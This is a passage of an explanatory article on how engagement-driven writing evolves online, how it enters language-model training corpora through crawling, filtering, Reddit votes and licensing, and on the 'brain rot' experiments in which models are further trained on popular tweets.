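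Respected newspapers also adopted these features, which fits the creator game, but most of the features aren't bait in themselves. A headline with a verb and a pronoun may be more informative than a noun phrase. Forward reference, such as "Here's Why", is the closest to bait because it refers to something that only the article explains. Nickl and colleagues tried to measure it by counting pronouns, question words and a few set phrases, but those also occur in informative headlines.

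The greater length of headlines may have little to do with attention. Web headlines have more room than print headlines, which have to fit a column. Articles in the New York Times also grew longer, which suggests that space became less limited, though longer articles also leave more room for advertisements. In an earlier study that Nickl and colleagues cite, journalists who rewrote headlines for the web made them longer even though this didn't bring more clicks. They may have been following a convention about how online headlines should sound. More competition doesn't always lead to longer titles, either. The titles of English novels became shorter in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as the number of novels grew.

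Having more room for headlines does not explain their growing negativity well, because negative wording did not depend on a headline's length. The titles of scientific preprints became more positive over time, so the trend was not common to all English titles. Negative words also attracted extra clicks at Upworthy. The growing negativity therefore looks more like an adaptation to readers' attention than the other changes in headlines do, although some of it could reflect worse news.

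Even so, the pressure could have come from something other than engagement ranking. Like Upworthy, the New York Times tests different headlines for the same article on its readers, and a newspaper that does this would learn to write for clicks even if no platform ranked its articles. Nickl and colleagues don't try to separate these causes. They relate each feature only to the year of publication, and over the same years publishing became cheaper, online style became more informal and competition for readers increased.

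### Are comments getting simpler?

Most text on social platforms comes from ordinary users, not the professionals who write headlines. *The Evolution of Language in Social Media Comments* (Di Marco, Loru and colleagues, 2024) examined nearly 300 million English comments from Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, Reddit, Voat, Gab, Telegram and Usenet, a system of discussion groups older than the web. The study could trace changes over time on five of these platforms. Comments became shorter and used fewer different words on Facebook, Voat and Usenet, but not on Twitter or YouTube.

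They also measured vocabulary variety with Yule's K, which reflects how likely two words picked at random from a text are to be the same, so a higher K means a less varied vocabulary. More recent comments tended to have a higher K on all five platforms, but the association was far stronger on Facebook than on the others. Comments also became less repetitive, as measured by how much a standard compression program can shrink them. Both findings can hold because a short comment can rely on common words without repeating whole phrases. Short texts also compress less, so the drop in repetition could partly result from comments getting shorter.

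Comments on Usenet became simpler even though it had no likes or engagement ranking, which makes it hard to blame feeds for shorter and plainer comments. Individual users' vocabularies also looked similar across platforms, and most users kept introducing new words at a steady rate. Di Marco and colleagues conclude that platforms only partly influence the complexity of comments, and that most of the pattern reflects how people generally behave online.

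New users are another possible explanation. As more people came online, the mix of commenters changed, so the average comment could have changed even if each person's writing stayed the same. Di Marco and colleagues compared users with similar levels of activity, but those users could still have differed in education, age or reasons for commenting.

*The Digital Flynn Effect* (Smirnov, 2017) found that posts on the Russian social network VK became more complex over nine years. The study covered public posts by 942,336 users in Saint Petersburg, excluding reposts and posts with links. It measured complexity by average word length, which was higher among graduates of schools with better exam results. Average word length increased every year. Fifteen-year-olds in 2016 used longer words than users of any age had used in 2008, so aging can't account for the increase. New users can't account for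 it either, because in any given year people wrote similarly whether they had joined recently or long before.

The history of published English also runs against a simple story of decline. Pilgrim, Guo and Hills (2021), in *The Rising Entropy of English in the Attention Economy*, measured word entropy in American texts from the 1810s to the 2000s:

H = −Σ f log₂ f

Here f is each distinct word's share of the text. A text that uses four words equally often has an entropy of 2. If one of the words makes up half the text and the other three split the rest equally, the entropy is about 1.8. Entropy is higher when a text uses more distinct words or uses them more evenly.

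Word entropy has risen since about 1900 in fiction, non-fiction, news and magazines. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute this to competition for attention. They argue that when readers can easily switch to something else, writers have to offer more information per word to keep them. If they are right, the same competition that encourages bait has also made writing denser. The rise began about a century before social media feeds, so engagement ranking can't have started it.

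Pilgrim and colleagues found even higher entropy in text from Twitter and Reddit, but this is weak evidence of how people write there. They made each sample by joining many short posts, and a text that changes author and subject every sentence or two is bound to have a varied vocabulary. The tweets also date from the spring of 2009 and appear in chronological order.

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because comments on Facebook could become plainer while magazine articles became denser and VK users chose longer words. None of the three measures shows whether a text is true, useful or angry. *Involvement drives complexity of language in online debates* (Amadori, Cirulli and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,016 influential Twitter accounts that posted about Covid-19, the COP26 climate summit or the war in Ukraine. Accounts with more negative and offensive tweets tended to use more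 complex language. The study didn't track changes over time, but it suggests that online text could become more hostile without becoming simpler. A developer who used complex vocabulary as a sign of good text might then keep hostile text.

### When platforms change their rules

Long-run trends can't isolate the effect of ranking because so much else changed in the same years. Since chatbots became popular, language models have also influenced how people write. Sudden changes in a platform's rules offer a better test because the cost of publishing and the general style of English don't change overnight.

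Upworthy is the best-known case. In 2013, when Facebook's ranking favored links that drew many clicks, Upworthy's stories filled feeds. Facebook then gave more weight to other signals, such as likes, shares, comments and time spent reading, and Upworthy became less visible and its business faltered. This shows that ranking can determine which style succeeds. It's weaker evidence that ranking changes how individual writers write, since Upworthy had built its business on that style and lost readers when the ranking changed.

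In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking again to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. Facebook researchers with access to the company's data found that publishers and political parties responded by shifting their posts toward outrage and sensationalism, according to internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen later disclosed. This is the most direct evidence that professional writers adapt to a change in ranking.

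Outsiders have found it harder to establish what the change did. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, one team saw a shift in favor of Republican groups in late 2018, although Democratic groups posted more often. The timing roughly matches the change, but the researchers said they couldn't identify the cause without seeing the algorithm.

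The largest increase in word length that Smirnov found on VK came between October and November 2010, just after the site merged users' personal pages with the news feed. Smirnov thinks the redesign was probably the reason. If so, a change in how the site displayed posts altered how people wrote within weeks. But the redesign was a change of layout, and the study doesn't show that VK began ranking posts by engagement at that point.

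The 2021 Twitter experiment could have provided a cleaner test, because it changed the ranking for some users while leaving it unchanged for others. Mummalaneni and colleagues report how much the boosted users posted afterward, but not whether their tweets became angrier, shorter or more like the ones that had done well.

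## How engagement-shaped text enters training corpora

Writers' habits can affect a language model only if their text reaches a training corpus, and most web text never does. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) began with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and kept 3.8 trillion, less than 2%. Popularity helps a text at some stages of this reduction and makes little difference at others. The relevant kind of popularity also varies, since crawlers count links, deduplication removes copies, and some quality filters depend on votes.

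### Which pages a crawler fetches

Common Crawl scores whole domains by harmonic centrality, a link-based measure, and every page inherits its domain's score. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) explains that a higher score makes the crawler more likely to visit a domain and to take more pages from it. The crawler also gives priority to pages that are new or that it hasn't fetched for a while. It may therefore miss a widely shared essay on an obscure personal site and save an unread page from a well-linked university site.

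Some marketers now try to increase their sites' centrality in the web graph. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) describes a free tool that shows site owners how about 18 million domains rank. Burns, who works at Common Crawl, suggests that one link from a site at the core of the web could do more than dozens from isolated sites. The incentive can therefore change how people place links as well as how they write.

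A platform that blocks the crawler supplies few pages, even if it is central in the link data. Burns names Facebook among the highest-ranking domains in that data, but Facebook has long blocked Common Crawl. Facebook.com, reddit.com and x.com are all missing from Common Crawl's list of the 500 domains that supplied the most pages to its December 2025 archive. The last domain on the list supplied about 78,000 of the archive's 2.2 billion pages, so each of these three supplied less than 0.004%. The blogging service Blogspot supplied the most, with 19.4 million pages, or 0.9%.

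Well-linked pages don't seem to be especially good training data. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025), in *CRAW4LLM*, simulated several crawlers on a collection of 900 million English pages. One prioritized pages with the most incoming links, one chose pages at random, and one prioritized pages linked from those that Li and colleagues' quality filter scored highly. Yu and colleagues trained a small model on 20 million pages from each crawler and compared these models with one trained on highly scored pages from the whole collection. The link-based crawler's model reached 70% of that model's test performance, the random crawler's 78%, and the filter-guided crawler's 95%.

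The number of links to a page also correlated little with its filter score, so a well-linked page is more likely to enter the crawl but not much more likely to pass the filter. Li and colleagues found something similar when they divided pages into fifths by PageRank, a measure that gives more weight to links from well-linked sites. Models trained on any one fifth did slightly worse than a model trained on a random mixture. Both studies measured performance with tests of knowledge, language and reasoning, which may not reflect what readers value.

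### Extraction, duplicates and simple rules

A saved page contains code, menus and notices as well as writing, so the developer has to extract the main text. In an example from Li and colleagues, Common Crawl's extraction of a 1990 New York Times list of flea markets kept dozens of menu items, including "Share This Page", while a stricter program returned little except the list. On average, Common Crawl's versions of pages were about twice as long as those from the stricter programs.

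This step doesn't systematically favor popular pages. It tends to remove buttons and counters, so a popular post usually enters the training data without its like count. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text third parties add to ordinary web pages can also reach training corpora.

Deduplication then works against popularity, because popular text has more copies. Suppose a crawler has a 5% chance of collecting any particular copy of a text. A text that exists in only one place has a 5% chance of entering the corpus. If people have copied another text to 100 sites, the crawl will contain five copies of it on average, a hundred times as many. After perfect deduplication, the corpus contains that text at most once, with a probability of 99%. Its advantage has fallen from a hundredfold to about twentyfold.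 In general, with n copies and a chance c of collecting each one, the probability that the text survives is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

Training corpora can contain repeated pages even after deduplication. Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) explain in *GneissWeb* that FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, removed near-duplicate pages only within each crawl. But about half of the pages in a monthly crawl have appeared in earlier crawls, according to Baack, and the best-linked domains appear repeatedly. FineWeb could therefore contain several copies of the same page, and this is more likely for pages on well-linked domains.

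GneissWeb, which IBM researchers built from FineWeb, goes further by removing repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, keeping only the first occurrence. A phrase like "This changes everything" is only a few tokens long, so it can appear in any number of threads without counting as a duplicate. Deduplication can therefore remove extra copies of a viral post while leaving the many posts that imitate its style.

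Developers also apply simple rules about form, which can exclude social posts and headlines regardless of their popularity. C4, Google's filtered version of Common Crawl, omits lines that don't end in a punctuation mark and pages with fewer than three sentences. These rules would exclude a page containing one short post and most headlines, though a headline ending in a question mark or exclamation mark would pass. The change in headlines that Nickl and colleagues measured would therefore be much less visible in C4 than on the news sites.

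### How Reddit votes became quality labels

OpenAI began using readers' votes to select training data in 2019, when it built WebText, the training corpus for its early language model GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted varied web text but found too much unintelligible material in Common Crawl (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). Having people check the pages would have been very expensive, so they collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, roughly upvotes minus downvotes. They took this score as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

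The rule produced 45 million links. After Radford and colleagues extracted the text, removed duplicates and cleaned it, slightly over 8 million documents remained. They left out Wikipedia because many other datasets already included it.

A score of 3 is a low minimum, because Reddit gives each new post one point and the post then needs only two more upvotes than downvotes from other people. The rule excluded links that Reddit users had ignored or disliked, but it didn't give viral pages extra weight, since a page with 30,000 points entered WebText once, just like a page with 3. The score also didn't show that voters had read the page, because they could upvote a link after seeing only its title.

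OpenAI didn't release WebText, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen made an open version of about the same size. OpenWebText2 added later links and other languages, and its ready-to-use version kept WebText's minimum Reddit score of 3. Its documentation describes the use of Reddit votes as the key innovation behind WebText, because it replaced expensive manual selection.

Reddit votes gained much more influence when developers trained classifiers on the pages those votes had selected. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a filtered version of Common Crawl called Pile-CC by keeping pages that resembled OpenWebText2. OpenAI used a similar filter for GPT-3's training data, with Wikipedia, books and web pages selected through Reddit as the examples of good text. Such a filter can keep a page that nobody has posted on Reddit because it reads like pages that Reddit users upvoted.

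Baack objects that Reddit users are too similar to one another to judge quality for everyone, and that some belong to toxic communities whose favorite links probably entered OpenWebText2 too. The minimum score makes this problem worse because three points count the same in every forum, whether it is devoted to harassment or chemistry.

### The DataComp-LM filter

Li and colleagues used votes from a single, more suitable forum. They trained a classifier on 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. About 100,000 of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a largely machine-written collection of instructions and answers, and the rest came from r/explainlikeimfive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

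Each ELI5 example paired a question with its highest-scoring answer. The question needed a score of at least 0, the answer needed at least 5, and the discussion needed at least three comments. If two answers tied, Li and colleagues chose the longer one.

The classifier, made with a program called fastText, learns a weight for each word and each pair of neighboring words. For a new document, it computes

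score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

where m is the average of the document's weights. An average of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and an average of 2 gives 0.88. Li and colleagues scored every document that had passed the earlier steps and kept the top 10%. The classifier has no information about a page's likes or links, and it can't check facts. A false explanation gets the same score as a true one if the two use the same words and word pairs.

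To see how much the choice of examples mattered, Li and colleagues trained several classifiers, filtered the same pool with each, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on each filtered set. The core score below averages performance on 22 tasks, with 0 meaning random guessing. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, on which guessing scores about 25%.

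| Examples of good text | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Reddit votes were used in producing both the best and the worst core scores. A vote can evidently be useful or nearly useless as a label, depending on what people are voting on. An ELI5 answer also resembles the tests more closely than a typical linked page does, since it answers a question. The best filter used ELI5 together with OpenHermes, so the table doesn't show how much ELI5 contributed.

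The votes played a smaller role in this filter than it might seem, because the bad examples were random web pages rather than ELI5 answers with low scores. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish forum explanations and chatbot-style answers from ordinary web pages, and had little opportunity to learn what makes an explanation popular. A filter trained on randomly chosen ELI5 answers might have worked almost as well, if the forum's moderators had already removed the worst of them.

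Whatever the votes contributed, later training datasets reuse the text that the filter selected. Those 3.8 trillion tokens became a public corpus called DCLM-Baseline. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a language model whose general web training text is DCLM-Baseline without its news and creative writing. Zyda-2 combines text from DCLM with three other collections.

Other developers have reused the classifier without copying its strict threshold. GneissWeb combines it with a second classifier, trained on machine-written textbooks and stories and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. Together with other filters, the two classifiers keep about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, so a page is much more likely to be kept than in DCLM-Baseline. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, September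 2026) still describes the filter as widely used but finds that it keeps too little text about code.

Yu and colleagues propose a crawler that would apply the filter at the start of the process. It follows links from pages that score highly, so the choice of examples from ELI5 would influence which pages it fetches. They have tested the method only in a simulation, not on the live web.

### Votes as preference data

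Votes have a more direct effect when developers use them in post-training. A common technique is to train a preference model, which reads a question and an answer and gives the answer a score r. Its training data consists of pairs of answers to the same question, with a label showing which one people preferred. Training reduces

−log [1 / (1 + e^−(r(preferred) − r(other)))]

so the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. The assistant can then learn to write answers that the preference model scores highly. Developers usually pay raters to compare answers, but question-and-answer sites already have millions of answers with votes.

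Anthropic researchers used such votes early on. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues trained preference models on data from Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, before training them further on raters' comparisons. They gave each Stack Exchange answer a score of

log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number

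and added 1 if the person who had asked the question accepted the answer. Answers with a negative vote total got −1. An answer with 31 upvotes scores 5, and so does an accepted answer with 15. The logarithm keeps a famous answer from counting for hundreds of times more than a merely good one, and the extra point gives weight to someone who may have tried the solution.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, released in 2023, contains about 385,000 comparisons between comments from 18 Reddit forums, including ELI5. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so the dataset includes a pair only if the newer comment has more votes. Longer visibility alone is therefore less likely to explain the higher vote count.

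Unlike the DataComp-LM filter, these datasets use votes to separate better-liked from less-liked answers to the same question. If voters reward confidence or jokes as well as accuracy, the preference model can learn to do the same. Developers seldom describe their preference data in full, so it's unclear how much forum votes have influenced current assistants.

### Is an upvote the same as a like?

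ELI5 asks its users to judge whether an answer explains the matter clearly. Its rules require direct replies to a question to be explanations, which removes many jokes before anyone can vote for them. Users can also vote an answer down. On X, someone might like a post because it's funny, because it comes from a friend or because it insults a politician they oppose, and people who dislike the post have no equally public way to lower its count.

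Platforms also differ in how they use reactions. X's ranking can count a hostile reply in a post's favor, whereas an angry correction on ELI5 doesn't raise the score of the answer it corrects, and readers convinced by the correction can downvote the answer. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, an ELI5 vote seems more likely to come from the reflective self, because readers usually come to the page to understand something.

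Still, engagement and users' values can't be opposites, since likes agreed moderately well with those values in the data from Epstein and colleagues. Readers can also upvote hastily on ELI5. Most readers of a question about black holes want a simple explanation because they don't know the subject, so they're unlikely to notice a mistake. A fluent wrong answer could easily get more upvotes than a correct but awkward one. Someone who learned about the mistake would probably withdraw their upvote, so it didn't reflect their considered values.

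A vote on ELI5 is therefore better evidence of clarity than of truth. The votes behind WebText are weaker evidence of either, because they came from every kind of forum and, according to Radford and colleagues, could mean that a link was "just funny". A direct test would show ELI5 voters an expert's verdict on each answer and ask whether they would still vote the same way.

### Posts that come directly from platforms

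Platforms that block crawlers can still supply text by contract. Reddit agreed to license its posts to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI three months later. In its 2024 share prospectus, Reddit valued the licensing contracts it had signed by that January at $203 million, over terms of two to three years. The Google and OpenAI agreements both give access to Reddit's data interface, which supplies each post's score as well as its text. The two companies could therefore use votes to select or label posts without a classifier, but the public announcements don't reveal whether they do.

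Meanwhile, open access has shrunk. Dolma, an open training corpus, included Reddit posts and comments that anyone could download until Reddit changed its policy in 2023. *FlexOlmo* uses the same posts as an example of data that was once public and is now closed. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, reports that Reddit planned to start testing a login-only mode in the last quarter of 2026, partly to keep AI companies from scraping its content. If the change became permanent, ordinary crawlers would lose access to most of the content they can still reach on the site, while licensed companies could continue to use it.

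Licensing hasn't grown as fast as investors hoped. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributes a 21% fall in Reddit's share price to an earnings report that announced no new agreements. In the following quarter, Reddit earned $847 million from advertising (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026) out of $895 million in total revenue (EconoTimes, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*, 2026). Licensing therefore brought in at most $48 million, or about 5% of the total. Reddit has a far stronger financial reason to keep people on the site than to improve its posts as training data.

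X and xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, have belonged to the same company since 2025, so xAI doesn't need an outside license to train Grok on X's posts. According to X's help pages, it may train Grok on users' posts, and users can opt out in the settings. In June 2025, X changed its developer terms to forbid others from using its posts to train general-purpose models.

Meta stated in its 2023 report on the language model Llama 2 that the training data contained nothing from the company's products and services, but the documentation for Llama 4, released in 2025, lists public posts from Facebook and Instagram among the sources.

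The owners of these platforms also have much more detailed engagement data than any crawler could collect, including how long people looked at each post. They could use it to favor popular posts or leave out posts that users hid or reported. The documents about Grok and Llama 4 don't explain how the companies select posts for training or how many they use.

### How much social media text do models train on?

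In the last step, mixing, the developer decides how much of the training text comes from each source. The developer can add all of Stack Exchange to filtered web pages, for example, or repeat Wikipedia several times. Mixing doesn't favor popular texts within a source unless the developer weights them by votes, but it can give a whole platform a far larger share of the training text than it would have in a crawl.

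Adding other sources to web text doesn't always improve a model. Li and colleagues tried a mixture of 67% web text and 33% text from sources such as Wikipedia, books and Stack Exchange. Compared with web text alone, the mixture raised the core score by 2.2 points when the web text was C4, but lowered it by 1.2 points when it was DCLM-Baseline. A developer with a strong web filter may therefore have less reason to add forum posts separately.

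Few developers publish the share of social media in their training data, but *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), the report on a Hebrew language model, states that social media makes up about 17% of the model's Hebrew data. Hebrew makes up 75% of the corpus, so at least about 13% of the corpus comes from social media. This share may be unusually high because there is much less Hebrew text than English text to choose from. It also includes blogs, which many people wouldn't count as social media.

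In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against the same list of criteria. Only three releases described the types of sources in their corpus well enough to pass, and all three came from projects that also share their data and code. None of the 27 releases that share little beyond the model itself passed, although 23 of them gave the total size of the corpus. Some of the failing reports give partial information, such as broad categories of text.

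Newer reports sometimes disclose less. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and the proportion of each, but Meta's later reports had no equivalent list. The audit also leaves out models that can't be downloaded, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Each of the three big platforms supplied less than 0.004% of the pages in Common Crawl's December 2025 archive. If a filter kept 10% of all pages but every page from Reddit, Reddit's share would rise tenfold, to less than 0.04%. This is a rough upper limit for text that comes only from Common Crawl, since earlier archives may contain more and a share of pages differs from a share of tokens. But a developer whose training data has a much larger share of Reddit text probably got it some other way, such as through a license, an old download or a separate crawl.

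This limit covers only pages on the platforms' own domains. The copy of Malk's thread on Twitter Thread Reader would count as an ordinary web page, as would a news article that quotes ten posts from X. News stories with headlines written for clicks would count as news. Even if every developer published the share of social media in its corpus, that figure would therefore understate how much of the text people wrote for engagement.

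## What training on high-engagement text does to a model

Developers rarely disclose how much engagement-optimized text they use, so researchers can study its effects by training a finished model further on a known amount of it. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues did this with posts from Twitter. "Brain rot" is a popular term for the harm that endless trivial content supposedly does to people's minds. The first version came out in October 2025, and a more cautious revision followed. The results below come from the revision unless otherwise stated.

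### The brain-rot experiment

Xing and colleagues drew on a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. The first counts a tweet as junk if it has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined. About half of the tweets met the length condition and only 3% met the popularity condition. Control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no reactions. So few tweets met both control conditions that the control set came to only 1.22 million tokens, and the researchers sampled the same amount of junk.

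The second definition is based on content and is closer to engagement bait. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled tweets as junk if they contained features such as conspiracy theories, clickbait wording or boasts about exotic vacations. Its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time. The two definitions pick out largely different tweets. In the conference submission of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, the correlation between a tweet's popularity and its quality label was only 0.065. The label's correlation with length was 0.46, partly because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to count very brief tweets without context as junk.

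The experiment used four models that were already post-trained: Meta's Llama 3 8B and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model went through continual pretraining, with three passes over a mixture of junk and control tweets. It then trained on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers from the public Alpaca dataset, because training only on tweets leaves a model poor at following instructions.

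The tests covered four areas. In the first, the model had to reason step by step through grade-school science questions. In the second, it had to find and combine information scattered through about 4,000 tokens of text. To test safety, GPT-4o rated the risk of the model's responses to harmful requests. To test personality, the model was given descriptions of situations, and its choices were scored for traits such as psychopathy. The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores out of 100 under the first definition of junk.

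| Share of junk in the tweets | Science questions | Long texts | Risk on harmful requests | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 75.7 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 0% (control tweets only) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| Original model, no tweets | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 2.2 |

Replacing all the control tweets with junk lowered the science score by 15 points and the long-text score by 19. These are large drops for so little text. The long-text drop came mostly from the harder tasks. After training on pure junk, the model could still find a single hidden item nearly every time, but its score for tracking the values of variables through a text fell from 86.3 to 22.4.

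With 20% junk in the training data, the science score fell only slightly, from 72.1 to 71.2, and the long-text score didn't change.

The psychopathy scores are much harder to interpret. Control tweets alone raised the score from 2.2 to 39.7, and a mixture with 50% junk gave a lower score than the control tweets. The effect also seems to occur mainly in Llama. Qwen2.5 7B scored 1.1 after training on pure junk and 0.3 after training on control tweets. Qwen3 4B scored 21.5 before training on any tweets and 2.1 after training on pure junk.

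Junk in the second sense, tweets chosen for their sensational content, did less damage. Training on only this junk lowered Llama's science score from 76.6 to 67.7 and its long-text score from 93.8 to 86.2. But with a mix of 80% junk and 20% good tweets, the scores were 77.6 and 92.9, about the same as with no junk.

The size of the drop also varied widely among the four models. Qwen3 4B, the newest, was the least sensitive: training on pure popularity-based junk lowered its science score from 90.3 to 86.4 and its long-text score from 94.1 to 93.3. Xing and colleagues summarize the results across models with Hedges' g, which divides the average difference between junk and control by the spread among the models. They report values above 0.3 for reasoning and long texts, a modest effect. But the original models' science scores ranged from 43 to 90, and a spread that wide makes g small even when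 one model's score drops sharply. With only four models, the individual results are more informative than g.

### Skipped reasoning

After training on junk, Llama often answered the science questions immediately, although it was prompted to think step by step. Xing and colleagues call this thought-skipping. In one analysis, the model got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the wrong answers by type of failure. About 75% contained no reasoning, and another 12% contained reasoning but had no plan or left out planned steps. Factual errors accounted for 12% and faulty logic for less than 2%.

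Thought-skipping looks more like a change of habit than a loss of knowledge. A model trained on thousands of fragments under 30 tokens long may have learned to be brief. When the test didn't ask for reasoning, training on only junk text lowered the score from 46.2 to 41.6, compared with a drop of 15 points when it asked for reasoning. Thought-skipping can't explain the smaller drop, so something else must have changed too.

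Xing and colleagues also tried to repair the junk-trained model's answers without retraining it. GPT-4o-mini pointed out the flaws in each answer, and the model tried again. After six rounds, it skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model and made far fewer mistakes. This doesn't prove the model still had the knowledge it needed, because GPT-4o-mini is a stronger model and its feedback included corrections of facts and logic. When the junk-trained model criticized its own answers instead, it skipped less reasoning but made even more mistakes.

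Repetitive wording doesn't seem to be the cause. Distinct tokens made up 3.5% of the junk text and 3.3% of the control text, so a developer who screened for varied vocabulary wouldn't have told the two apart.

### Popularity and length

Junk and control tweets in the main comparison differ in both popularity and length, so either could explain the difference in scores. Xing and colleagues therefore ran the experiment again, choosing tweets by length alone and then by popularity alone. The table shows how each junk-trained model's scores differed from those of its control. The bottom row uses the control tweets from the first version of the paper, so it doesn't quite match the table above.

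| How the tweets were chosen | Science questions | Long texts | Risk on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |
| Both | −17.6 | −19.5 | +11.2 |

Popularity mattered more than length for the science questions, but less for long texts. The two effects overlap, since choosing tweets by both criteria did little more harm to the science score than choosing by popularity alone. Popular short tweets also led to more thought-skipping than short tweets in general. The model gave no reasoning in 75% of its 501 wrong science answers after training on popular short tweets, compared with 30% of 402 after training on short tweets in general.

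This is the most surprising result in the paper, because like counts weren't part of the training text. Popular tweets must differ from unpopular ones in ways the model can learn from the words. They could contain more punchlines and unsupported opinions, which would fit the skipped reasoning. They could also come disproportionately from celebrities and fan accounts, while tweets with no reactions may often be replies that make sense only in a conversation. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an influential account can make a poorly written post popular, and they leave the mechanism unexplained. The test shows that selecting tweets by popularity produces a different kind of text, but it doesn't show that writing for engagement caused the damage.

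### Ordinary tweets and web pages

The control group in the main comparison is nearly as artificial as the junk, because a developer who collects tweets wouldn't normally get only long ones with little engagement. The revision adds two more realistic comparisons, one with randomly chosen tweets and one with pages from C4, a filtered version of Common Crawl. Both used the same number of tokens and training procedure as the junk.

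| Text used for continual pretraining | Science questions | Long texts | Risk on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long tweets with no reactions | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Web pages from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on web pages lowered scores on the science questions as much as training on random tweets did. So more than half of the 20-point drop between the original model and the junk-trained one also occurs with text unrelated to social media feeds. Llama 3 8B had already been through extensive post-training, and almost any further training on raw text could undo some of that. The same goes for safety, where training on web pages raised the risk score by 14 points.

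The pattern is different for long texts. The model kept most of its ability to handle them after training on web pages but lost 17.5 points after training on random tweets, so tweets in general are particularly harmful here. Training on short, popular tweets instead lowered the score by another 5.4 points.

Comparing short, popular tweets with random ones gives the best estimate of the added effect of selecting by engagement, although it still mixes popularity with length. Models trained on the short, popular tweets did worse by about 10 points on the science questions, 5 on long texts and 6 on safety. When the models weren't prompted to reason on the science test, the scores were almost the same (41.6 for short, popular tweets and 42.3 for random ones).

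### How lasting is the damage?

Tuning on the 5,000 Alpaca examples repaired some of the damage before the main tests. Immediately after training on pure junk, Llama scored 30 on long texts, compared with 81 after training on control tweets. The tuning raised these scores to 72 and 91. Much of the initial loss was therefore a failure to follow instructions, which a small amount of tuning can fix. On science questions without step-by-step reasoning, the gap between the junk and control models didn't shrink.

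Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the models with the full Alpaca dataset of about 50,000 examples, which has 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data. The best repaired models remained 17 points below the original on the science questions, 9 on long texts and 17 on safety. Further training on control tweets worked less well, which isn't surprising, since those tweets also lowered the scores of an undamaged model.

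These results show that fine-tuning on Alpaca doesn't repair the model, but a better method might. Judging by the token counts, an average Alpaca example has only about 120 tokens, including the question, so the dataset is poorly suited to teaching a model to reason at length again. Developers can also use long worked solutions and reinforcement learning, but Xing and colleagues tested neither. Whether post-training can also remove values that a model picked up earlier is a separate question.

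The damage also depends on the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the model and can matter more than the choice of tweets. In the main experiment, which used a rate of 0.00001, training on pure junk left the long-text score at 71.0. At a tenth of that rate, the score was 87.6. At ten times the rate, junk brought it down to 11.6, and even the control tweets brought it down to 40.3.

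The drawback of a low learning rate is that the model learns less from the new text. The average training loss, the −log p measure described earlier, fell from 4.57 to 3.03 at the lowest rate and 2.20 at the highest. This means the probability the model gave the correct next token rose from about 1% to about 5% at the lowest rate and 11% at the highest. On science questions answered without reasoning, the difference between junk and control was still 4.1 points at the low rate, down from 4.6.

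The larger Llama 3 70B's score on those questions also fell after training on pure junk, from 57.8 to 52.7, about as much as the 8B model's. But Xing and colleagues compared the 70B model only with its original version, not with one trained on control tweets, so some of the drop may come from the extra training itself.

### A narrower claim

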